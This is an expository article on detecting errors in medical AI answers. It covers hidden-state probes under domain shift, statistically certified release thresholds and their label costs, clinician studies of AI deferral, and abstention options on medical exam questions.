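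SpikeScore has drawbacks for a hospital. It requires 20 times as many replies, and none of the six question sets is medical, legal or financial. It should also miss the confident errors that repeated sampling already misses, because a model that maintains the same wrong answer throughout the conversation would produce steady scores with no spike.

A simpler option is to give the probe inputs that carry less information. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input for probes. When training and test questions came from the same set, few inputs did better than raw hidden states and attention patterns. When the test questions came from a different set, that advantage shrank considerably, and compressed inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how spread out the internal states were, held up better. Ten probabilities can hold little information about the topic, whereas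 the thousands of numbers in a hidden state can encode the topic, format and wording. Larger probes also generally transferred worse than linear ones, presumably because they can fit more of these details.

Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven of their question sets together and applied them to single claims in long texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes were trained without labels from these texts, but they did about as well as methods based on repeated answers and needed only one answer. Results varied by model and subject, and for some combinations the probes performed close to chance. Judge models produced all the labels.

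Variety in the training data seems to help more generally. In *CHORD* (2026), ordinary detectors trained on six benchmarks scored 0.64 to 0.68 on a seventh, compared with the 0.57 that Deng and colleagues found after training on one. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. CHORD's own method, which uses relations between layers and tokens, reached 0.78. Varied training prompts may also explain why the probes by Obeso's team still worked on HealthBench. A hospital would do better to collect a few graded answers from every department than all of them from one.

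### Right answers that turn wrong

Conditions can also change while the subject stays the same. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, then altered the answer options. In one version, they added the option "None of the options is correct" and left the right answer in place. In the other, they replaced the right answer with this option, making it correct. They measured uncertainty in eight ways, using token probabilities, agreement among ten answers, or both. None of these methods read the models' activations.

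Adding the option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the right answer lowered it by 12 to 33 points, but the models' uncertainty rarely rose to match. The earlier test on Indian medical exam questions had a similar result.

Fazla and colleagues then asked whether uncertainty on the *original* question predicts which right answers will turn wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, the probability of the chosen letter gave these results:

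| Change to the options | Right answers that turned wrong | AUROC for predicting them |
|---|---|---|
| "None" added | 25% | 0.80 |
| Right answer replaced by "none" | 60% | 0.65 |

So uncertainty helps predict how fragile a right answer is. That could help a hospital decide which answers to check before it changes a form's layout or list of options. The prediction is much weaker when the right answer disappears, which is the more dangerous case. At an AUROC of 0.65, if you randomly pair an answer that later failed with one that held up, the one that failed looks safer about a third of the time. Fazla and colleagues don't consider the signal reliable enough for individual cases.

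How well the uncertainty scores worked also depended on the type of image. They worked best on MRI questions, where the same model was right 69% of the time. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, it was right only 32% to 34% of the time, and no score had an AUROC above about 0.60. If a radiology department validated a signal on MRI scans and pathologists then used it on tissue slides, it could fail where the model makes the most errors.

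### Why detectors fail and why nobody may notice

A linear probe measures hidden states along one direction, *w*. If δ is the average hidden state of wrong answers minus that of right ones, the probe separates the two groups by w·δ on average. For example, if *w* is (1, 0) and δ changes from (2, 0) in the old domain to (0, 2) in the new one, the gap falls from 2 to 0, although the two averages are just as far apart as before. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that most of the signal lies in δ, and that δ in one question set is nearly perpendicular to δ in another. After 500 graded answers from the new set, a probe on Mistral-7B recovered to an average AUROC above 0.70.

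The direction can be wrong because the probe learned a cue, such as the JSON prompts in RAGTruth, that tracked errors only in the old questions. It can also be wrong because the model makes different errors in the new domain. A detector trained on questions from a surgical ward may have learned from answers with wrongly recalled doses. On a children's ward, the typical mistake may be giving a correct adult dose without first getting the child's weight, and the surgical training data would contain few examples of that mistake.

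A new error rate causes trouble even if the detector ranks answers as well as it ever did. Suppose it always catches 70% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, and two wards each send 1,000 questions:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 300 |
| Flagged | 130 | 280 |
| Released | 870 | 720 |
| Wrong answers among those released | 15 (1.7%) | 90 (12.5%) |

An answer released on ward B is seven times as likely to be wrong as one released on ward A, so ward B needs a stricter threshold than the one that was safe on ward A.

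The longer queue on ward B would alert the pharmacists, but a detector that has stopped working may not lengthen the queue at all. Suppose a third ward has 50 wrong answers in 1,000, like ward A, but the detector flags 13% of all answers whether or not they are right. It still flags 130 answers and releases 870, so the workload looks normal, but about 43 of the released answers are wrong instead of 15.

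The pharmacists might notice that only six or seven of the 130 flagged answers are wrong, when they usually find 35. They could easily take that as good news, because a more accurate model would also lower the number. To tell whether the model has improved or the detector has become less reliable, they would need to know how many of the released answers are wrong, but nobody reads those answers.

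Software can check without labels whether the new questions differ from the old ones, for example by comparing average hidden states. A difference is a reason to test the detector again, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works. The trivia probe worked on questions about cities and failed on maths problems, though both were new to it. To measure how well the detector works on the new questions, a pharmacist has to grade a random sample of the answers it let through.

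## How many local labels a reliable threshold needs

A small sample of graded answers can miss a high error rate. Suppose a pharmacist grades 20 of the answers that a detector released and finds no mistakes. If one in ten released answers were wrong, this would still happen 12% of the time (0.9^20). A hospital that wants to guarantee an error rate needs to know how many answers to grade.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many local labels a reliable threshold needs for questions about medical images, such as X-rays and tissue slides. It also compared two ways for a hospital to use its labels. The hospital can use all of them to set a threshold for an existing signal, or use half to retrain a probe and the other half to set the threshold.

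### The Learn-then-Test procedure

They set thresholds with a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for prediction models of any kind. The user chooses a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, and a confidence level, here 95%. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose candidate thresholds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted the graded answers by confidence and took 100 evenly spaced scores.
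2. For each candidate, count the graded answers it would release and the errors among them. From these counts, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. Correct for testing many candidates. A bad threshold can pass by luck, and 100 tests give it many chances. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed 5% risk by the number of tests, so each candidate gets a risk of only 0.05%.
4. Among the candidates whose upper bound is within the tolerance, keep the most permissive one, which releases the most answers. If no candidate passes, release nothing.

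*Certified coverage* is the share of new answers that the resulting threshold releases, or zero if no candidate passes. With at least 95% probability, the error rate among released answers will stay within the tolerance on future questions like the graded ones. This guarantee applies to the average across released answers, not to any particular answer.

### Why labels run out

A simplified version of step 2 shows how many labels this takes. Suppose a threshold would release *n* of the graded answers and all of them are right. If the true error rate were equal to the tolerance τ, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − τ)^n. The threshold passes if this chance is no more than 0.05% (5% divided by 100 tests):

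(1 − τ)^n ≤ 0.0005, so n ≥ ln(0.0005) / ln(1 − τ)

For a tolerance of 20%, *n* must be at least 35. The table gives the smallest group of released answers that can pass in this and other cases:

| Tolerance | No errors, one threshold tested | No errors, 100 thresholds tested | One error, 100 thresholds tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 | 46 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 | 96 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 196 |

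Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a slightly stricter bound, which requires error-free groups of 39, 82 and 168.

These numbers count only the answers above the threshold. If a signal is reliable only for its most confident 10% of answers, a hospital has to grade about 1,490 answers to get 149 in that group.

Real groups also contain errors, and the number of labeled answers needed grows quickly as the error rate approaches the tolerance. Certifying a 20% tolerance takes 161 answers if 16 of them are wrong. Certifying a 5% tolerance takes roughly 5,000 if 4% are wrong.

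Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that avoids the correction, called *fixed sequence testing*. The user tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strict to permissive, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so error-free groups of 14, 29 and 59 are enough. Because an early failure ends the search, the user has to start with a threshold that releases enough answers to pass. The strictest threshold might release only five, which is too few even if all five are right.

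### Nine signals on medical images

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters that accept images, using three question sets. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, PATH-VQA has 6,111 about pathology, and GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties. They took the labels from half of each set and tested the thresholds on the other half.

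Two of the nine signals used token probabilities, three involved asking the model again, and four were probes. The researchers trained the probes on questions about everyday photographs, because a hospital without medical labels would have to start with a probe built elsewhere. The table shows how the signals ranked answers and how much they could certify at a tolerance of 20%, using all the available labels:

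| Signal | AUROC, SLAKE | Certified coverage, SLAKE | AUROC, GMAI-MMBench | Certified coverage, GMAI-MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.659 | 11.5% | 0.626 | 7.1% |
| Token entropy | 0.658 | 11.5% | 0.625 | 7.1% |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 9.9% | 0.617 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.632 | 0% | 0.557 | 0% |
| Confidence averaged over paraphrases | 0.634 | 3.6% | 0.608 | 0% |
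| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.628 | 0% | 0.580 | 0% |
| InternalInspector (probe) | 0.681 | 7.6% | 0.603 | 0% |
| CCPS (probe) | 0.543 | 0% | 0.523 | 0% |
| BICR (probe) | 0.695 | 6.0% | 0.627 | 2.1% |

On PATH-VQA, no signal certified anything.

BICR, a probe trained to respond differently to a real image and a blank one, ranked answers best on both sets, but token entropy certified more answers. InternalInspector also certified fewer answers than token entropy, despite a calibration error of 3.1% on SLAKE. AUROC and calibration error measure a signal's average performance, but certification depends on the number of errors among the most confident answers, so a hospital that chose a signal by its AUROC could end up with one that certifies fewer answers.

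These coverage figures are *pooled*, meaning that a single threshold has to work for all five models' answers together. The models' accuracy on SLAKE ranged from 47.5% to 72.3%, so a pooled threshold has to be strict enough for the weak ones. A hospital would normally use one model and set a threshold for it alone. For each of the three most accurate models, the best signal certified between 48% and 55% of the SLAKE answers.

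### Thresholds without a guarantee

A hospital could choose a threshold without certifying it statistically, by taking the most permissive one at which no more than 20% of the released answers in its sample are wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this rule with different models, probes, label budgets and random samples. It found a threshold in 778 cases, and in 409 of them the error rate on new questions exceeded 20%. With certified thresholds, the error rate exceeded 20% in only 1 of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%.

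A failure rate of about half is expected, because the rule selects a threshold that only just meets the tolerance in the sample. The true error rate is therefore about as likely to be above 20% as below it.

Certified thresholds are safer but release fewer answers. For BICR on the answers of InternVL3.5-14B, the most accurate model on SLAKE, the uncertified threshold released 54.7% of the answers, and 21.8% of those were wrong. The certified threshold released 32.2%. In many other cases, no threshold passed, so there are only 210 certified cases to compare with the 778.

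Releasing every answer with a score of at least 0.8 needs no labels, but it did little better than the uncertified rule. For BICR and InternalInspector, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where any answer met this cut-off, and reached 72.3% in the worst case.

### Retraining the probe or setting the threshold

The researchers then gave a hypothetical hospital a fixed number of labels. It could use them all to set a threshold for the existing probe, or train a new probe on half of the labelled questions and set its threshold with the rest. These are the results for BICR on SLAKE at a tolerance of 20%, averaged over five random samples of labelled questions:

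| Model | 500 labels, threshold only | 500 labels, half for retraining | 1,000 labels, threshold only | 1,000 labels, half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All five pooled | 0% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

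With 1,000 labels, retraining raised pooled coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. The best result without retraining was 11.3%, from token entropy. With 250 labels or fewer, neither approach certified anything for the pooled models.

Retraining the probe was a mistake for Qwen3-VL-8B. With 500 labels, the existing probe certified 48.7% of the model's answers, while the retrained one certified only 5.1%. Part of the drop came from having only 250 labels left to set the threshold. But with a total budget of 250 labels, all used for the threshold, the existing probe still certified an average of 29.5%, so the retrained probe was probably worse for this model. It had learned from only about 200 questions, as the researchers held back another 50 to decide when to stop training, whereas the existing probe had learned from 20,000 questions about photographs.

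Retraining was not always worthwhile, even with 1,000 labels. For Gemma-3-27B, the existing InternalInspector probe certified 49.6% of the answers, while the retrained version certified 35.8%.

A hospital with few labels can also retrain on a smaller share of them. With 500 SLAKE labels, retraining BICR on a quarter of them gave a pooled coverage of 14.5% and a certificate in four of the five samples, compared with 9.8% and two of the five for the even split.

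A hospital could also try both approaches on the same labels and keep the better one, as long as it counts the thresholds from both as tests. With 200 tests instead of 100, the smallest error-free group for a 20% tolerance grows only from 35 answers to 38.

The other two question sets needed more labels. On PATH-VQA, retraining with 2,500 labels certified 11.4% of the pooled answers, while setting thresholds without retraining certified none with any number of labels. On GMAI-MMBench, that many labels certified 9.3% with retraining and 5.0% with token entropy.

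### What a stricter tolerance costs

An error rate of 20% is far too high for most medical uses, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their tolerances as illustrative. InternVL3.5-14B initially got 27.7% of the SLAKE questions wrong. After retraining, the hospital would review about 300 of every 1,000 answers, and up to 140 of the 700 released could still be wrong.

At a tolerance of 10%, no pooled threshold passed in the main experiments. InternVL3.5-14B reached an average coverage of 26.9% after retraining, although with some samples no threshold passed. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% when all the labels were used to set the threshold. In both cases, experts would still have to read about three-quarters of the answers.

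At 5%, nothing passed for any model, signal or question set. A shortage of labels is one reason on SLAKE. When retraining uses half of 1,000 labels, 500 remain, and 168 error-free answers would be about a third of them.

More labels would not necessarily have helped. GMAI-MMBench had 10,878 labelled questions, enough to certify the 5% tolerance if a signal's most confident 2% of answers had all been correct, but no signal was that reliable. A hospital in this position needs a better signal or a more accurate model rather than more graded answers.

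### When 1,000 labels count as fewer

The guarantee assumes that the graded answers are independent, but they often aren't. Each question in the pooled results has five answers, one per model, and a hard question tends to produce several errors. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore treated each question as one observation. When they counted every answer separately instead, BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE rose from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the guarantee was false, since the error rate at that threshold, averaged over questions, was 20.9% on the test half.

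SLAKE also has only 180 images, with almost 12 questions about each. The labelled and test questions share these images, so the main results apply to new questions about familiar images. To extend the results to new images, the researchers repeated the analysis, treating each image as one observation. With 1,000 labels, BICR's pooled coverage fell from 6.8% to zero without retraining and from 37.6% to 30.6% with it.

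A pharmacy faces the same problem if its 1,000 graded questions are about only 100 patients. Grading one question about each of 500 patients might support a stronger guarantee than grading ten about each of 100, and it would require grading half as many questions.

### What the retrained probe learned

Retraining might only teach a probe which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same labels as the retrained probe, but gave it only the words of each question and the question's category in the dataset, without the image, the answer or the activations.

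| Question set | AUROC, existing BICR | AUROC, question only | AUROC, retrained BICR | Certified coverage, question only | Certified coverage, retrained BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 0.695 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 13.3% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 0.627 | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 0.589 | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0% | 11.4% |

The question-only classifier ranked answers better than the existing probe on all three sets, so much of the improvement in AUROC from retraining could come from recognising risky questions. But the classifier certified far less than the retrained probe. One likely reason is that it gives similar scores to all questions of the same type. If a model gets 75% of the questions about organ position right, the classifier can't pick out a subset that the model gets 90% right. The retrained probe also uses the activations, which differ from one image to the next.

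The probe may still fail to detect when the model ignores the image. The models clearly used the images, since replacing them with black ones turned 61% of the right answers into wrong ones. But on GMAI-MMBench, some answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped the medical image for unrelated photographs. These answers were slightly less accurate than the others, so a good signal should have given them slightly lower confidence. Only P(True) did. The researchers retrained two probes, but neither improved.

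### Who graded the answers

The judge model, GPT-5-mini, graded these answers by comparing each one with the dataset's official answer, at a total cost of about $41. No clinician graded any of them. One of the researchers, who is not a medical expert, checked 200 free-text answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 96.5% of those verdicts. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge had rejected an answer that the researcher accepted.

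Even at 96.5% agreement, the judge's errors matter when the tolerance is strict. The check implies that the judge marks about 4% of right answers to SLAKE's open questions as wrong, though this estimate is rough because it rests on three disputed answers out of 50. If the judge does the same for confident answers, a group with no real errors would appear to be 4% wrong, and certifying a 5% tolerance would take thousands of answers. These errors don't explain the failure on GMAI-MMBench, because the judge made almost none on multiple-choice questions.

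Using doctors as graders would not remove label errors. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians made yes-or-no decisions about each original case, such as whether the patient needed an in-person visit, and the majority vote became the label. On average, physicians matched the majority in only 90.5% of decisions. A hospital that relies on one grader per answer may therefore be unable to certify a 5% tolerance, while using three graders triples the cost.

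The guarantee also holds only while new questions resemble the graded ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a change in how staff phrase questions can invalidate the guarantee, for reasons similar to those that make detectors fail in new domains. The hospital would then have to grade a new sample and reset the threshold.

### What expert labels cost

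Expert labels for 1,000 answers can cost from about $1,000 to several hundred thousand dollars, depending mainly on how long an expert needs for each answer.

Short medical and legal answers are among the cheapest to label. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per item, or $4,000 per thousand. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, paid each legal expert about $75 to revise 20 question-answer pairs and evaluate 60 more, or about $940 per thousand. That rate assumes less than two minutes per item, so it probably wouldn't cover a difficult legal question.

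*JHealthBench-L* (2026) allowed more time, giving one physician 30 minutes to write each case and two others 15 minutes each to review it. Its 80 medical cases for testing models in Japan cost about 860,000 yen, or about 11,000 yen each. At the same hourly rate, 1,000 reviews of 15 minutes would take 250 hours and cost about 2.7 million yen.

Longer documents cost more to label. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents written by a model. The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document against a list of criteria, so 1,000 scores would take about 79 hours. Yang and colleagues value lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those at large firms and $125 for the others, although many worked for free. At those rates, 1,000 scores would cost about $79,000 from large-firm lawyers or $9,900 from the others.

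The same lawyers needed only 1.9 minutes to say which of two documents was better. Their choices also matched the intended order of quality more closely than their scores did. But the better of two documents may still be too poor to release, so comparisons can't replace right-or-wrong labels when a hospital or law firm sets a threshold.

Complex professional work is the most expensive to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on tasks from many occupations, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work. At median US wages this costs $86, or $86,000 per thousand, though according to the paper its experts would probably charge more. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. At that rate, grading 1,000 of the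 spreadsheets in the study by Krumdick and colleagues would cost over $375,000, since each takes more than two and a half hours.

Whether the labels are worth their price depends on how many reviews they save. If grading an answer takes as long as checking one in daily use, a hospital breaks even after this many new questions:

questions to break even = labels / certified coverage

| Case | Tolerance | Labels | Certified coverage | Questions to break even |
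|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B on SLAKE, retrained BICR | 20% | 1,000 | 70.0% | 1,430 |
| InternVL3.5-14B on SLAKE, retrained BICR | 10% | 1,000 | 26.9% | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B on PATH-VQA, retrained InternalInspector | 20% | 2,500 | 30.7% | 8,100 |

A busy hospital could collect any of these numbers of labels, but it would have to finish before a new model or a change in its questions forced it to start again.

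A hospital can avoid much of the extra work by collecting labels during a trial period in which its pharmacists check every answer anyway, because they only have to record their verdicts. Once the hospital starts releasing answers without review, it has to grade some of them separately to certify the threshold again.

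## Handing uncertain cases to clinicians

A threshold only decides which answers go to a person. The estimate for an analyst reviewing 200 answers about company filings assumed that the analyst corrects every error among them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested what clinicians do with the cases a tool hands to them. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them hospital doctors, physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

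The tool in this experiment was a clinical predictor, not a question-answering model. It used a patient's chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details to give a score from 0 to 100 to each of three possible causes of acute respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

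Each clinician diagnosed and treated nine written cases based on real patients, working without AI on the first three. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the tool's scores and 134 to see a version that withheld unreliable scores. This version replaced each withheld score with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that the message gave no hint about whether the patient had the condition.

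The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses, not an uncertainty signal, to choose which scores to withhold. At least four physicians had established these diagnoses from the medical records. The tool withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld scores. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians respond to a nearly perfect error detector. A real one would withhold more correct scores and let some wrong ones through.

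### More missed treatments

These are the results for treatment decisions where the tool's score was unreliable, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% (47–75%) | 50% (36–65%) | 55% (40–69%) |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% (18–67%) | 55% (28–79%) | 41% (19–68%) |
| Had the condition but went untreated | 31% (22–42%) | 41% (31–53%) | 42% (31–53%) |

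Seeing unreliable scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding those scores recovered only five. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 11 more went without it when the tool deferred than when clinicians worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

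Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome chosen in advance, looks better. It was 63% without AI, 53% with unreliable scores and 62% when the tool withheld them. An earlier analysis of the same experiment gave 66%, 56% and 64%. But the kinds of error changed, which a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice. In the earlier analysis, false diagnoses fell from 27% without AI to 21% when the tool withheld unreliable scores, while missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%.

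Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. The scores still shown for other conditions may also have drawn their attention. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the tool gives heart failure a score of 90 but defers on pneumonia. A clinician who thinks heart failure explains the breathlessness may not prescribe antibiotics. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could also have contributed to the missed treatments.

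Experience with decision support tools may help. When the tool deferred, missed treatments rose by two points among clinicians who had used such a tool before and by 13 points among the others. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so it doesn't show that training would solve the problem.

When the tool's scores were reliable, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those whose tool withheld unreliable scores. A hospital would have to weigh this gain against the extra missed treatments.

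The result also suggests that tests of error signals can overestimate how many decisions will be correct when uncertain cases go to clinicians. Researchers usually simulate deferral by combining a model's answers with decisions that clinicians made without AI. In this experiment, such a simulation would predict 62 correct treatment decisions for every 100 withheld scores, but clinicians made 55.

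### Sending guidance with the case

A system can also explain its uncertainty when it hands over a case. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) calls this *guided deferral*. The paper's language model reads radiologists' reports on MRI scans of the lower back. It decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the spine, which makes 18 decisions per report. It handles the clear decisions itself and passes the uncertain ones to a person with a short note.

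The note gives the main reason to think the condition is present, the main reason to think it isn't, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, a report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve root but never names the condition, foraminal stenosis. The model's note includes both facts and gives the condition a 60% probability.

The system has two ways to estimate this probability. One is the probability *t* that the model states in its note. The other, *e*, comes from a small neural network that reads the model's hidden states. It takes the final-layer hidden state at every token the model wrote, averages them, and estimates the probability that the condition is present. The researchers also tested the average of the two:

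m = (t + e) / 2

Confidence is the distance of the chosen probability *p* from 0.5, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1:

confidence = 2 · |p − 0.5|

A probability of 60% gives a confidence of 0.2, while probabilities of 3% and 97% both give 0.94. The system hands the decisions with the lowest confidence to clinicians first. This makes sense only if decisions with a probability near 50% are the most doubtful, so the formula depends on calibration.

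Strong and colleagues tested the system on 540 decisions, using a model with 13 billion parameters that they had trained on filtered answers from a larger one:

| Source of the probability | F1 | Calibration error (ECE) | Average error rate after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.2% |
| Hidden states | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.3% |

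The last column is the error rate on the decisions the system kept, averaged over all possible numbers of deferrals. The hidden states gave a clearly better signal than the stated probability. The error rates are low partly because about 95% of the labels in this collection are negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

Training the hidden-state classifier took 360 labelled decisions. The compressed model needs about 6 GB of graphics memory, so a hospital could run it on its own computers and keep patients' reports in-house.

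### Why rare conditions distort calibration error

When a condition is rare, a calibration error of 0.01 can hide large errors. The usual formula weights each group of predictions by size, and nearly all predictions for a rare condition fall into the group with the lowest probabilities.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions. In 955 of them it gives a probability below 10%, and the gap between its average probability and the actual frequency is only 0.01. The other 45 are spread evenly over the nine higher groups, where the gap is 0.30:

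ECE = 0.955 × 0.01 + 0.045 × 0.30 = 0.023

The result looks good, even though the model's probabilities are off by 30 points for every patient it rates as likely or fairly likely to have the condition. These patients include the uncertain cases that a deferral system has to identify.

Strong and colleagues propose an *imbalanced* calibration error, which gives small groups more weight. With ten groups and the setting they used, the weight of group *m* is

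weight_m = 0.7 · (n_m / N) + 0.3 · (1/10)

In the example, this raises the error from 0.023 to 0.097. The real hidden-state classifier's error rose from 0.01 to 0.08, which was still lower than the stated probability's error of 0.23.

The new measure is noisy when groups are small. If five patients each have a 50% chance of having a condition, the share who have it will differ from 50% by 19 percentage points on average through chance alone. Part of the 0.08 may therefore be noise, and finding out how much would require more labelled cases of the rare condition.

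### The pilot study

Strong and colleagues then gave the 30 least certain decisions in the test set to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of whom specialised in spinal disorders. Participants first made their own decision on each case. If it differed from the model's, they saw the model's note and could change their answer; otherwise they moved on.

All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. The notes helped both when the participant had been wrong and when the model was wrong, so participants were not simply deferring to the model.

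However, the pilot had no group that learned only that the model disagreed, so some of the improvement might have come from being told to think again rather than from the notes. Participants who agreed with the model's wrong answer never saw the reasons against it, so the system could not correct errors that people and the model shared. Spine specialists might also gain less from the notes than these participants did.

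The two experiments differ in when people saw the AI's opinion. Jabbour's clinicians saw the scores before they decided, and wrong scores made them less accurate. Strong's participants committed to an answer first, which may have kept them from simply adopting the model's view. The participants and tasks also differed, so a hospital would need to test both orders with its own staff. LaRocco's team found that US prescribers wanted a summary of competing options, and guidance fits that wish.

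### When the clinician would do no better

A model's uncertainty is not in itself a good reason to hand over a case. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the clinician would have a 55% chance, deferral makes the outcome worse. A better rule compares the two:

defer if P(clinician is right) > P(model is right)

An earlier system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to the usual clinical process. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested it on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening. In the UK breast screening programme, two readers normally examine each mammogram, with arbitration if they disagree. Compared with this process, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without increasing the rate of missed cancers.

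That result came from existing, de-identified mammograms, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. The test therefore could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew an AI had passed them a case. A comparison like CoDoC's also requires more data than an ordinary error signal, because the hospital needs to know how often its clinicians, as well as the model, are right on the same kinds of case.

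### Giving the model an option to abstain

The simplest way to let a question-answering model hand over a case is to include "abstain" as an answer option. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain*, using 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the most important clue, and one with both changes.

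The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. A larger set means more uncertainty. The set contains every option whose probability exceeds a cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 10% and the options have probabilities of 62%, 21%, 12%, 4% and 1%, the set contains the first three. The researchers used 30% of the questions to choose a cut-off that would make the set include the right answer at least 90% of the time.

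These are the average set sizes on MedQA, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and the share of questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original | Option to abstain | Clue removed | Both changes | Abstained, full question | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 3% | 4% |
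| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38% | 49% |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option to abstain increases uncertainty far more than removing the clue does. This is true on average over all their models, but not for GPT-4.1, Llama or Phi-4 in the table. Part of the increase is automatic, because an extra option makes a larger set possible even if the model's confidence in its answer has not dropped.

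The option also didn't make the models abstain at the right times. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but nearly as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54% to 38%. Llama and Phi-4 almost never abstained, although removing the clue had lowered their accuracy by about 15 points.

Human annotators checked 50 of the questions with answers from Qwen models. They judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of the 49 incomplete questions they labelled. The models abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. The paper does not report whether the annotators were clinicians.

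The GPT results may be unreliable. All four GPT models have an abstention rate of exactly 0% in every test, including GPT-4.1-nano, which did barely better than guessing in some tests. A model that picked answers almost at random would sometimes pick "abstain", so the zeros may come from how the researchers processed the answers. In the step-by-step tests on MedQA without worked examples, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also have identical results for the original questions and those with the clue removed, which looks like a copying error.

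The researchers told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, which may also have discouraged abstention. They also tried showing the models four solved questions, drawn from a pool in which some incomplete questions had "abstain" as the right answer. On incomplete MedQA questions, these examples raised abstention from 13% to 29% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 49% to 22% for Qwen2.5-7B. Letting Qwen models reason before answering made them slightly less likely to abstain.

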